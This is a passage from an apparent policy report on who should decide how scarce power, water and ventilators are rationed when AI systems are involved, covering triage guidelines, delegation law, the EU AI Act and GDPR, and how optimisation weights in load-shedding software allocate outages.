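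The framework lets the Secretary depart from the guidelines in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to a dam or to public health. The departure must be temporary, go no further than necessary and set no precedent. A utility could put the same three limits on an AI system's departures from its list.

Some of the Secretary's duties depend on a computer model. The Secretary must consult the states and tribes if the bureau's monthly projection, which assumes a median inflow, shows Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet within 12 months. If the bureau adopted an AI forecast that was ten feet lower, the consultation would begin sooner under the same rule.

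### Who activates crisis standards of care

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, described three conditions that American hospitals plan for. In conventional operation, patients get normal care. In contingency operation, staff postpone surgery, convert wards and substitute drugs, and patients do about as well as usual. In a crisis, some patients get worse care than they need, or none, and crisis standards of care apply.

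State governments normally activate crisis standards of care, through the governor or the health department. In September 2021, for example, the director of Idaho's health department activated them during a surge of Covid-19, first in the north of the state and then statewide, after hospitals requested it and an advisory committee met. Once the standards are active, doctors are no longer bound by the ordinary standard of care, and in many states they have some protection from lawsuits. A hospital can run out of ventilators before the state acts, and its doctors then have to ration without that protection.

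An AI system that tracked beds and staff across a state could show officials earlier that hospitals were close to a crisis. Officials should still decide whether to activate crisis standards of care, because activation changes what patients can legally expect from their doctors and because officials have hours or days to decide.

### One patient under New York's guidelines

New York's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*, which a state task force published in 2015 for use in an influenza pandemic, show how triage by score works. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with severe influenza needs a ventilator and only one is free.

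Her doctor first checks a short list of exclusion criteria, which are conditions that kill almost at once even with full treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to resuscitation, or burns that leave a 10% or lower chance of survival. The list does not include age or disability. She has none of the conditions on it.

The next step is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, a score that hospitals already used in intensive care. It rates each of six systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain) from 0 for normal function to 4 for failure, so the total runs from 0 to 24. Her lungs and circulation score 3 each, her kidneys 2 and her clotting 1, for a total of 9. A score of 8 to 11 gives her intermediate priority, so she gets a ventilator only if nobody in the highest category is waiting. A score above 11 would put her in the lowest category,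 with no ventilator.

A man with a score of 10 also needs the ventilator. Being one point better off doesn't give her priority under the guidelines, because everyone in a category is treated as having about the same chance of survival. The hospital chooses between them at random. If one of the two were a child, the hospital could choose the child, but age plays no other part in the guidelines.

She wins the draw, and the hospital reassesses her after 48 hours and again after 120. If her score has fallen to 6, she keeps the ventilator. If it is still 9, she moves to the lowest category and can lose the machine to a waiting patient with better prospects, while her doctors continue her other treatment or make her comfortable. Taking ventilators away from patients is the harshest part of the scheme, but without it the first patients to arrive would keep every ventilator however badly they were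 doing.

New York did not activate the guidelines in the spring of 2020, so this procedure has never been fully tested there. The SOFA score has been tested, and it predicted deaths poorly. Raschke and colleagues (2021) applied it to 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score correctly identified which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 66% for age alone. A hospital that used SOFA in that pandemic would have told families that it was choosing the patients most likely to survive, when its choices were little better than a lottery.

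### Why the treating doctor does not choose

In New York's scheme, the treating doctor collects the data, and a triage officer or committee with no contact with the patient assigns the category. Many other plans divide the work the same way.

The main reason to separate treatment from rationing decisions is that a doctor owes loyalty to each patient. A doctor treating one patient cannot fairly compare that patient with a stranger, and a doctor treating both has to betray one of them. Separating the roles also makes decisions more consistent across wards and keeps facts such as a patient's wealth or race from the person who chooses. It spares exhausted staff from deciding alone, as doctors at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to after Hurricane Katrina. A committee spreads the responsibility more widely than a single officer does, but it is harder to convene at night.

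The drawback of this separation is that an officer who sees only numbers is unlikely to notice when one is wrong, and the doctor who might notice can no longer act on it. The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 model policy, which many hospitals adapted, let families and doctors appeal an initial decision only if the triage team had miscalculated the score. This left almost no room to depart from the rule when a score was calculated correctly but misleading.

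Software could easily do the work of a triage officer who decides from a data sheet, so this is the strongest case in a hospital for automating the application of a rule. But hospitals gave the job to a separate person so that someone impartial would answer for the choice, and software can't answer for it, even if it is impartial.

### The disability and age complaints

In March 2020, disability groups began filing complaints about state triage plans with the civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services. One complaint concerned a 2010 Alabama plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The office settled it in April, after Alabama had withdrawn the plan and agreed not to use such exclusions or strict age cut-offs. The office reached agreements with Pennsylvania the same month, and with Tennessee and Utah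 later that year.

Complaints also challenged plans that gave lower priority to patients who were likely to die within a few years of recovering. This rule counts against many disabled and older people even if the ventilator would save them. Tennessee and Utah switched to judging short-term survival instead. Disability Rights New York complained that under the 2015 guidelines, people who use a ventilator every day at home could lose it to someone else if they went into hospital. Several later settlements barred hospitals from reallocating personal ventilators.

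The score itself can also discriminate against disabled patients. SOFA rates brain function with a coma scale that includes how well the patient speaks. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak gets 2 points even though their brain function has not declined. If the illness alone would give that person 10 points, the total becomes 12, which in New York means no ventilator. The later agreements therefore required hospitals to make reasonable adjustments to the score for disabled patients.

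Age is harder to settle because it predicts survival, and in Raschke's patients it did so better than SOFA. A hospital that ignored age might save fewer people. The civil-rights office objected to using age as a cut-off, but a plan can still consider an older patient's weak heart. This often leads to the same result as an age cut-off, but the hospital must at least assess the patient's heart.

Federal rules issued in May 2024 extended some of these principles to all hospitals that receive federal health funds. One, under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, forbids them to deny treatment because of bias about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Another, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use age, disability or race as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This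 rule covers both paper and automated tools, so it would still apply to a triage score that a hospital moved into software.

### Germany's triage law

The American complaints produced separate agreements with individual states. In Germany, the question of who sets the order reached the Federal Constitutional Court twice.

In 2020, nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might pass them over if intensive care ran short. The Court ruled in their favour in December 2021. It held that Article 3 of the Basic Law, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, obliged the legislature to protect them in triage, and that the legislature had failed to do so. The Court left parliament to decide how, whether by setting criteria for who is treated first, requiring several doctors to take part in the decision, or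 choosing other safeguards.

The Bundestag responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age, frailty or quality of life as such. Two experienced intensive-care specialists had to assess the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, they had to call in a third. If a patient had a disability, the specialists normally had to consult someone with expertise in it. The law also banned withdrawing intensive care from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, so the reassessment in New York's guidelines would have been illegal in Germany.

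Doctors, including two emergency and intensive-care specialists from Bremerhaven, challenged the law, and the Court voided it on 23 September 2025. The operative text, published in the official gazette as Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c incompatible with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes the ruling as one about the occupational freedom of health workers.

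The Court struck down the triage rules because the wrong legislature had passed them. According to the law firm Heuking's note *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), limits on doctors' freedom to decide whom to treat can be permissible in principle, but the federation had no power to make these. It may legislate to fight infectious diseases, but the Court held that triage rules deal only with a pandemic's consequences. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people stressed that the Court had not examined the merits.

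In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), whose title stresses the value of doctors' freedom to choose treatment, the medical chamber in Bremen welcomed the ruling. Disability groups were dismayed. The Deutscher Behindertenrat warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that a patient's protection might now depend on where they live. The commissioners asked the 16 states to agree on uniform rules. In *Dr. Christos Pantazis zum heutigen Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, Bundestag member Pantazis (2025) called for clear guidelines that would also give doctors legal certainty.

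The 2021 ruling still requires a legislature to act, and after 2025 that duty seems to fall mainly on the states. FERC, a federal body, faced a similar problem in its October 2026 decision on data centres, when it had to ask whether ranking users was a matter for the states. If a hospital group installed the same triage software across Germany, it would in effect set a national order of priority for patients, which the Court has said the federal parliament may not do in this way.

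### What the rules leave to judgement

California's code requires a board to treat consumers alike if they use water for the same purpose, but it does not list the purposes. Cooling a data centre and cooling a brewery might be one purpose or two. "Domestic use" plainly covers drinking water, but could also cover filling a swimming pool. An AI system that allocated deliveries would have to classify thousands of customers, and each classification would raise or lower someone's priority. The board can publish its categories in advance, and the system can refer any customers who don't fit them to the board.

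On the Colorado River, the law itself leaves a gap. If the three states fail to sign, the Secretary must follow "applicable law" while some of them argue in court about what it requires. Software could calculate each state's cut under every reading of the law, but designers who built in only one reading would be taking a side in the lawsuit.

Filling in a triage score takes judgement, even though adding it up does not. A sedated patient cannot show how alert they would otherwise be, so someone has to choose between an earlier coma score and an estimate. New York's exclusion criteria end with an open category for any other condition that causes near-immediate death. The American settlements call for reasonable adjustments to the score without saying how many points to take off. A hospital also has to decide which parts of the medical record the software may read, because the full record contains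 much of what the triage officer is not supposed to see.

New York's guidelines give a patient 48 hours on a ventilator before the first reassessment, because the ventilator takes time to help. Software could recalculate the score every minute. A hospital that let the software reassign ventilators whenever the ranking changed would be applying a much harsher rule than the one the state wrote.

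## Laws on who may decide and what may be delegated to a machine

PJM's manual, California's water code and New York's triage guidelines each name a person or body to make rationing decisions. A utility that let software choose which circuits to cut off, or a hospital that let it reassign ventilators, would be handing over part of that power, which lawyers call delegation. Courts set limits on delegation long before anyone proposed delegating to a machine.

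### Limits on passing on public power

Most legal systems limit delegation in similar ways. A body can delegate only power it holds, must give the recipient a standard to follow, and stays answerable for the result. The German parliament's triage law failed the first requirement because the federation never had the power to make it.

The European Court of Justice set limits on delegation in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which regulated coal and steel in six countries, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it supervised them, but not wide discretion, because the recipient's choices would then replace those of the body the treaty had made responsible.

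*Meroni* binds EU institutions, not local utilities, but its distinction between executive and discretionary powers is useful for rationing. Disconnecting the next circuit on a published list is an executive task, while writing the list or departing from it takes discretion.

In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, and the Supreme Court has been stricter about delegations to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court took the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025),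 where a private company calculated the size of a telephone subsidy fund but the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. The private North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) depends on this arrangement, since its reliability standards bind nobody until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

State courts apply their own tests, which matter more here because states govern most retail supply and hospital care. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to eradicate the boll weevil. The court asked, among other things, whether a public agency could review the foundation's actions, whether the foundation had a financial interest in them and whether the legislature had given it adequate standards. A court could ask the same questions about a company that sold a city both a priority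 ranking and the software to apply it.

These cases limit governmental power, which an investor-owned utility may not be exercising when it chooses which circuits to shut off under its own plan. Its regulator and its published terms of service limit it instead. An organization can also be accountable without being liable for damages. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, so people who lost power in the 2021 storm could not sue it for their losses and had to rely on the state's utility commission and legislature to hold it to account.

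### Whether software can make a legal decision

Software is not a legal person, and courts generally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. If a utility's program disconnects a street, in law the utility has disconnected it. This keeps the utility answerable, but it doesn't settle whether the official named in a statute made the decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer, Pintarich, settle his debt without paying further interest. The office later told him that nobody had decided to waive the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the office because a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and no official had done so. The dissenting judge thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology.

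If a court followed the majority in a shortage, an emergency declaration made by software alone might not count, and cuts that depended on it could be unlawful. A legislature can prevent this by statute. Australia's social-security law lets the responsible official arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the official's own. Such a clause establishes who is answerable, but the legislature must still decide which decisions it covers.

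### A statute that names the decider

New York law gives a state commission the power to restrict gas use in a shortage, and it does not mention computers. Under section 66 of the Public Service Law, reproduced in New York State's *General powers of commission in respect to gas and electricity*, the Public Service Commission may order factories to cut back or stop using natural gas if it is satisfied that supply cannot meet the reasonable demands of households. Its orders may not total more than four months in a calendar year.

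The legislature set the order of priority, with homes before industry, and the commission decides when to enforce it. Under a related provision, if the commission finds after an investigation and a hearing that a shortage has created a public emergency, it can order a gas company with spare gas to transfer it to one that is short, in return for just compensation.

An AI forecast could be part of the evidence for either finding. But the commission has to be satisfied, so commissioners who adopted a forecast they could not question would risk a legal challenge. Elsewhere in section 66, the legislature lets the commission delegate to its secretary the minor power of postponing the date when a new rate schedule takes effect, but the provisions on shortages contain no such clause.

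The section lets the commission correct a utility's practices if they are "unjustly discriminatory or unduly preferential", so a utility whose software spared one of two identical factories would need to be able to give a reason. The section doesn't rank one factory against another.

### When the EU treats rationing software as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but leaves member states to choose who may ration. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III (European Union, 2024) lists uses that make a system high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list also covers emergency patient triage because such systems make decisions "in very critical situations for the life and health of persons", according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's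 *AI Act Documents*.

It is uncertain whether load-shedding software is a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for efficiency or optimisation unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

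Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) had proposed a narrower reading. Under it, an AI system would be high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The utility's government must also have designated it a critical entity under a separate directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one water company and not at its neighbour. A utility need not tell its software supplier whether it has been designated.

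The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* put most advisory tools outside the high-risk class. Software that forecasts demand is not high-risk, nor is a system that warns a control room of a coming outage, even though operators may switch loads in response. A water-pressure sensor is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it does so to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it does so for an operator to check. An assistant like NLR's eGridGPT could plausibly fit either description.

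None of the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines involves choosing which customers lose supply. The closest is a traffic-control system that gives some road users priority over others, which the Commission counts as high-risk partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances. By analogy, an AI system that chose which circuits to disconnect to keep the grid from collapsing would probably be high-risk too. A utility could reply that its under-frequency relays would prevent a collapse if the AI failed, and under the draft guidelines regulators should consider whether a backup exists.

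The definition also fits rationing badly because it is mostly about failure, while a rationing system takes supply away from people even when it works as designed. Software that kept the grid stable by cutting off the same poor district every evening would not have malfunctioned. The draft guidelines also exclude components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm such as "rights infringement".

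The boundaries are clearer for hospitals. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, a system that prioritizes emergency-department patients is high-risk, as is one that a local authority uses to allocate limited hours of home care, which effectively rations it. The European Commission excludes software that estimates healing times for bed management from the high-risk category, even though such estimates can affect who gets a bed. Systems that allocate intensive-care beds could be covered either as emergency triage or as access to a public healthcare service.

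A utility probably can't avoid these rules by splitting the work between several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as covering linked and agentic systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. But the guidelines are not binding, as the draft acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

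### The patient and the disconnected household

Even if both systems are high-risk, the Act protects the people affected by them differently, because Articles 27 and 86 exempt critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems in Annex III. They must identify who is likely to be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and of the main elements of the decision.

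| Protection | Patient ranked by an emergency triage system | Household cut off by a high-risk grid system |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of the system (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Yes, if the hospital is public or provides a public service | No |
| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Yes | No |
| Complaint to the authority that enforces the Act (Article 85) | Yes | Yes |

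A triaged patient therefore has rights under the Act that a disconnected household lacks. The European Commission treats AI that scores people's credit to determine their access to electricity as high-risk under another part of Annex III, and Article 86 applies to that part. A customer applying for an electricity contract could therefore demand an explanation for a low credit score, though not for being disconnected later.

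There is some case for the exemption. A cut usually falls on a whole circuit, so an individual explanation might contain little more than the circuit's place on a list. Publishing how a grid protects itself could help an attacker. But neither is a reason to exempt a utility from assessing beforehand which groups its system is likely to cut off most often. The utility could do that without publishing the circuit list.

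A patient's right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is uncertain. The article covers only Annex III systems, but triage software that makes a clinical assessment may be a medical device, which can be high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules instead. The draft guidelines do not clearly settle whether a triage device counts as high-risk under both. A patient refused a ventilator may also die before anyone explains the decision, and the article does not expressly give the right to relatives.

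None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed those for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it needed the delay because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. A system already in use on the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installed load-shedding software in November 2027 could keep using it outside the Act as long as it avoided a major redesign.

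### Decisions with no person involved

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards can permit such decisions. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data, as triage does.

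Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A hospital's use of software to rank patients could likewise count as an automated decision if the triage officer almost always followed the ranking.

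The more precisely a utility can ration power, the stronger the legal claims of the households it cuts off. A utility that cuts power to a whole circuit may not have processed personal data about anyone on it. If it uses smart meters to disconnect selected homes, it relies on customer records, so Article 22 probably applies. Smart meters would also let it keep a dialysis patient's power on without sparing the whole street.

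### Certified operators and licensed clinicians

American law more often protects decisions by specifying who must hold the job. NERC's standard PER-003 requires organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. EOP-011, the emergency standard that PJM's manual implements, calls for "operator-controlled" manual load shedding. Both standards are written for a person in charge, but neither expressly forbids that person to start a program that works through a list of circuits to disconnect. PER-003 also doesn't cover staff at utilities that only distribute power locally, although they may choose which streets lose power.

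California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The AI may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

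SB 1120 regulates insurers' decisions about medical necessity, so it doesn't cover a hospital committee's triage decisions in a crisis. When two patients need the last ventilator, treatment is medically necessary for both, and the hospital refuses one because it has only one machine left. Federal emergency-care rules are somewhat more relevant because they require a qualified individual to perform the initial medical screening of anyone who comes to an emergency department. But regulators distinguish that screening from triage, which only determines the order in which staff see patients.

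SB 1120 is a useful model for a rationing law because it specifies which decision a person must make, what qualifications that person needs and what evidence they must consider. A utility commission could likewise bar any departure from the priority list until a certified operator has checked what the circuit feeds and approved the change.

### What a human in the loop must be able to do

A system in the EU's high-risk class stays there even if it has "a human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in its decisions. Companies often use the phrase to imply that a system satisfies the law. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, whatever part people play. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening, which is high-risk even though a human call-taker decides which calls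 to prioritise.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each supply cut or each patient's rank. A utility could therefore let software choose and disconnect circuits while an operator watched, provided the operator could really intervene.

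A dispatcher can review software's choices only if there is enough time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Last Time To Decide", the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time needed to carry it out. Suppose PJM orders a power cut within five minutes and switching takes one, so the dispatcher must decide within four. If the software takes three minutes and 20 seconds to produce a list of 20 circuits, the dispatcher has 40 seconds to check it, or two seconds per circuit. The dispatcher can still reject the list, but has no time to find out whether one of the circuits feeds a warming shelter.

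A better design would have the software prepare the list hours earlier and then mark only what had changed since the dispatcher reviewed it. Mussi and colleagues also note that grid rules designate a lead operator in advance, for example by territory or by escalation to management. Designating one matters as much as the override button, because a person who can stop the system but has no authority to choose other circuits can only make the shortage worse.

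Official security guidance supports giving people a real role, though it has no legal force. In December 2025, American and Australian cyber-security agencies, with partners in five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that control physical equipment. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. They also told operators to keep people responsible for critical decisions and to make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. The guidance covers equipment safety and does not address who should lose supply.

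### Where the law is silent

The laws described here contain no specific rule on who may ration when an AI system runs the supply. *AI systems in the energy sector*, by Heymann, Huang and colleagues, finds that AI regulation in the United States is divided by sector and relies mostly on voluntary risk assessment. Existing law protects the power to declare an emergency fairly well, because statutes often name the body that holds it. It protects the order of priority less well, because although a commission may have to approve a utility's written plan, nothing in these laws expressly requires it to approve the objective function of the software that carries out the plan.

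The largest gap in the law concerns machines that depart from the rules people gave them. Article 14 and SB 1120 address a person's power to overrule a machine, but not this case. Delegation law suggests that software needs express permission, with limits written beforehand, to skip a circuit listed for shutoff, even to spare a clinic.

The law is also unclear about what happens when an authorised person doesn't answer. NERC's standards require a certified operator at the desk, but do not specify what an AI system may do if that operator is dealing with another alarm when the deadline for a decision passes. A utility has to write its own fallback rule; otherwise the software's default setting determines whether the next street is cut off.

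## Theory: how an objective function rations, and who should set it

Before an optimiser can choose whose power to cut, someone has to write its objective function. None of the laws described above expressly requires a regulator to approve that function, so a utility's engineers or its software supplier may write it alone. They will mostly be choosing numbers that determine who loses power.

### The load-shedding formula

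Suppose a grid serves several districts and cannot meet all their demand. Let s₁ be the energy, in kilowatt-hours, that district 1 needs and does not get, s₂ the same for district 2, and so on. The standard problem is to

minimise w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each w is a weight, meaning the penalty for every kilowatt-hour that the district goes without. The answer has to respect the physics of the grid. Deliveries cannot exceed supply, no district can lose more than it uses, and no line can carry more than its rated limit.

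If the lines have spare capacity, the program cuts the district with the lowest weight first, then the district with the next lowest if that doesn't cover the shortage. The weights therefore serve the same purpose as a utility's list of circuits, and choosing them means setting the order of priority. However, a district with a high weight can still lose power if the only line that feeds it is overloaded.

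Some programs make the ranking explicit. In *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024), each load has a "criticality value" between 0 and 1, and the least critical loads lose power first. Many others weight loads by the estimated value of lost load, which is what each kilowatt-hour not supplied costs the customer. Economists often estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by adding up what firms would lose. People with less money can't pay as much, so a district can get a low weight because it is poor.

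Giving every district the same weight is still a choice. It tells the program to minimise the total energy cut, wherever the cuts fall. If the lines have enough capacity, every way of dividing the shortage gets the same score, and who loses power may depend on the order in which the solver searches. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) describes maximising the total as the default in all optimisation, and warns that on a power grid it treats some customers unfairly because of where they are connected.

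The other three decisions also correspond to steps in using the program. Whoever sets the size of the cut and starts the program is in effect declaring the emergency. Solving the problem applies the order, and changing a weight or a limit on the day departs from it.

### Three districts and 60 megawatts

A hypothetical grid must shed 60 megawatts for two hours, or a total of 120,000 kilowatt-hours. Districts A, B and C each draw 60 megawatts. Lost power costs $5 per kilowatt-hour in A, $8 in B and $25 in C. A has 100 homes where someone depends on a medical device such as an oxygen concentrator, B has 40 and C has none. The table gives medical risk in device-home hours, each of which is one hour without power in one of these homes.

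| Rule | Who loses power | Cost | Device-home hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | A, for two hours | $600,000 | 200 |
| Least medical risk | C, for two hours | $3,000,000 | 0 |
| Equal turns | Each district, for 40 minutes | $1,520,000 | About 93 |

All three rules are easy to program, and all keep the grid running. An engineer can calculate the table but has no engineering reason to prefer one row to another.

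A utility would probably want to count both money and medical risk. The usual way is to put a price on each device-home hour and add it to the cost. Cutting A then scores $600,000 plus 200 times the price, cutting B scores $960,000 plus 80 times the price, and cutting C scores $3 million whatever the price. Below $3,000 an hour, the program cuts A. Between $3,000 and $25,500 it cuts B, which neither of the simpler rules would have chosen, and above $25,500 it cuts C. Two sensible people could easily choose $2,000 and $4,000, and the program would black out A for two hours at the first price and B at the second.

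No price will make the districts take equal turns, because the penalties rise in proportion to the energy cut. The total penalty is always lowest when one district takes the whole cut, unless two districts tie. Anyone who wants turns has to add a limit or change the formula. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024) caps any block's share of the total cuts, for example at 20%. A 20% cap would be impossible to meet with only three districts. A 50% cap would make the program cut A and B for an hour each, resulting in $780,000 in costs and 140 device-home hours.

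The extra cost of equal turns depends on how much the districts differ. In a simulation of rotating outages, *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) found that equal turns cost 29% more than the cheapest schedule. In the invented example, they cost about two and a half times as much as the cheapest schedule because C's losses are so high.

Device-home hours are also a crude measure, because they treat two hours without power in one home as the same harm as one hour in each of two homes. If every device had a battery that lasted an hour, cutting A for two hours would leave 100 patients without a working device for the second hour, while 40-minute turns would leave nobody without one. Equal turns would then be as safe as cutting C, at about half the cost, but a program that only added up hours would not account for this.

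### Who bore the cuts in simulations

Researchers have tried much larger versions of this problem on computer models of grids. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones score best. Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, trained such a program to decide which lines to switch off when they might start a wildfire. It minimised the combined cost of buying energy, operating switches and leaving demand unserved, and each unit of unserved demand carried the same penalty everywhere on the grid.

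One of the test grids had 138 buses, the points where customers or power plants connect. In an extreme fire scenario, the program learned to cut off loads 17, 18, 19 and 21, so that almost no power flowed through the fire zone. There were 0.20 line failures per simulated day, compared with 1.14 under the better of two conventional optimisers, and the average cost was 17% lower.

Cutting off four loads early may well have been right, since it prevented larger, uncontrolled outages. But the program received only the state of the lines and switches and the demand at each bus, so it couldn't distinguish a dialysis clinic from a car wash with the same demand. To protect the clinic, a utility would have had to raise the penalty for cutting off its power before training the program. Training took just under three hours on a laptop, which is practical when a storm is days away but too slow once the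 shortage has begun.

In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) put fairness into the formula. They simulated planned power shutoffs during ten days of high fire risk in June 2021, on a 73-bus test grid laid over southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. Their basic optimiser, which weighed fire risk against the total energy cut, removed 92.8% of the fire risk and cut 13.7% of demand, but the cuts fell very unevenly. The formula also gave more weight to preventing fires on days when the forecast risk was higher, an automatic daily adjustment that is close to declaring an emergency.

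The researchers then tested three fairness rules. One set a higher penalty for cutting power to places that had already lost more, with older cuts counting for less. It spread the cuts much more evenly, and total cuts rose only to 14.7% of demand. Another rule narrowed the gap between the places that had lost the most and the least, and in one run total cuts reached 43.7% of demand. The researchers suspect that the solver cut power needlessly in well-supplied places to bring them closer to the rest. The two runs aren't quite comparable, because fairness made up a quarter of the score in the first and three-quarters in the second. Still, in the three-district example, switching off all three districts would satisfy the gap rule perfectly. Philosophers have long objected that strict equality can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which they call levelling down.

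Later work has looked at who is vulnerable as well as who has lost power. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) modelled repairs on a 33-bus grid in the 24 hours after a disaster. The cheapest plan left one area without power for 17 hours. A plan that did the most for the worst-served bus reduced this to 10 hours. It delivered only about 6% less energy in total but cost 52% more, so a utility that limited the extra cost to 50% would have ruled it out.

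They also gave each bus a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. When power was short in one connected area, bus 28, with a score of 5, stayed fully supplied for hours, while buses 29 and 30, with scores of 1, took a larger share of the cuts. The researchers had generated these scores at random, which is reasonable in a test, but in a real city the system would allocate power by the scores even if they were wrong.

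The same kind of index can also have the opposite effect. In *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025) multiplied each line's fire risk by the social vulnerability of the neighbourhoods it crosses, then limited the total risk. A line through a vulnerable area uses up more of that limit, so the optimiser is more likely to switch it off. This protects residents from fire but can leave them without power if the line supplies them. An official who approved "weighting by vulnerability" without reading the formula would not know whether it made power cuts in vulnerable areas more or less likely.

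A fairer plan can also restore more power. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), an equity-based repair plan restored more load than one that grouped areas by distance. In simulations of wildfire investment, *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) found that Indigenous and Hispanic groups lost a disproportionate amount of power when there was no budget for investment, and that the gap narrowed when equity was part of the objective. All of these results come from models. They are good evidence of how a formula distributes cuts, but they can't show which distribution is right.

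### Most lives, worst off first or equal chances

Medical ethicists have argued about that question for much longer than grid engineers have. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assessed eight principles under four headings: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefits, and rewarding social usefulness. They concluded that no single principle is enough and that no medical criterion is free of value judgements. The weights used to ration power on a grid also involve value judgements. Even if an outage does cost $5 per kilowatt-hour in district A, using that figure to decide who loses power is a moral choice.

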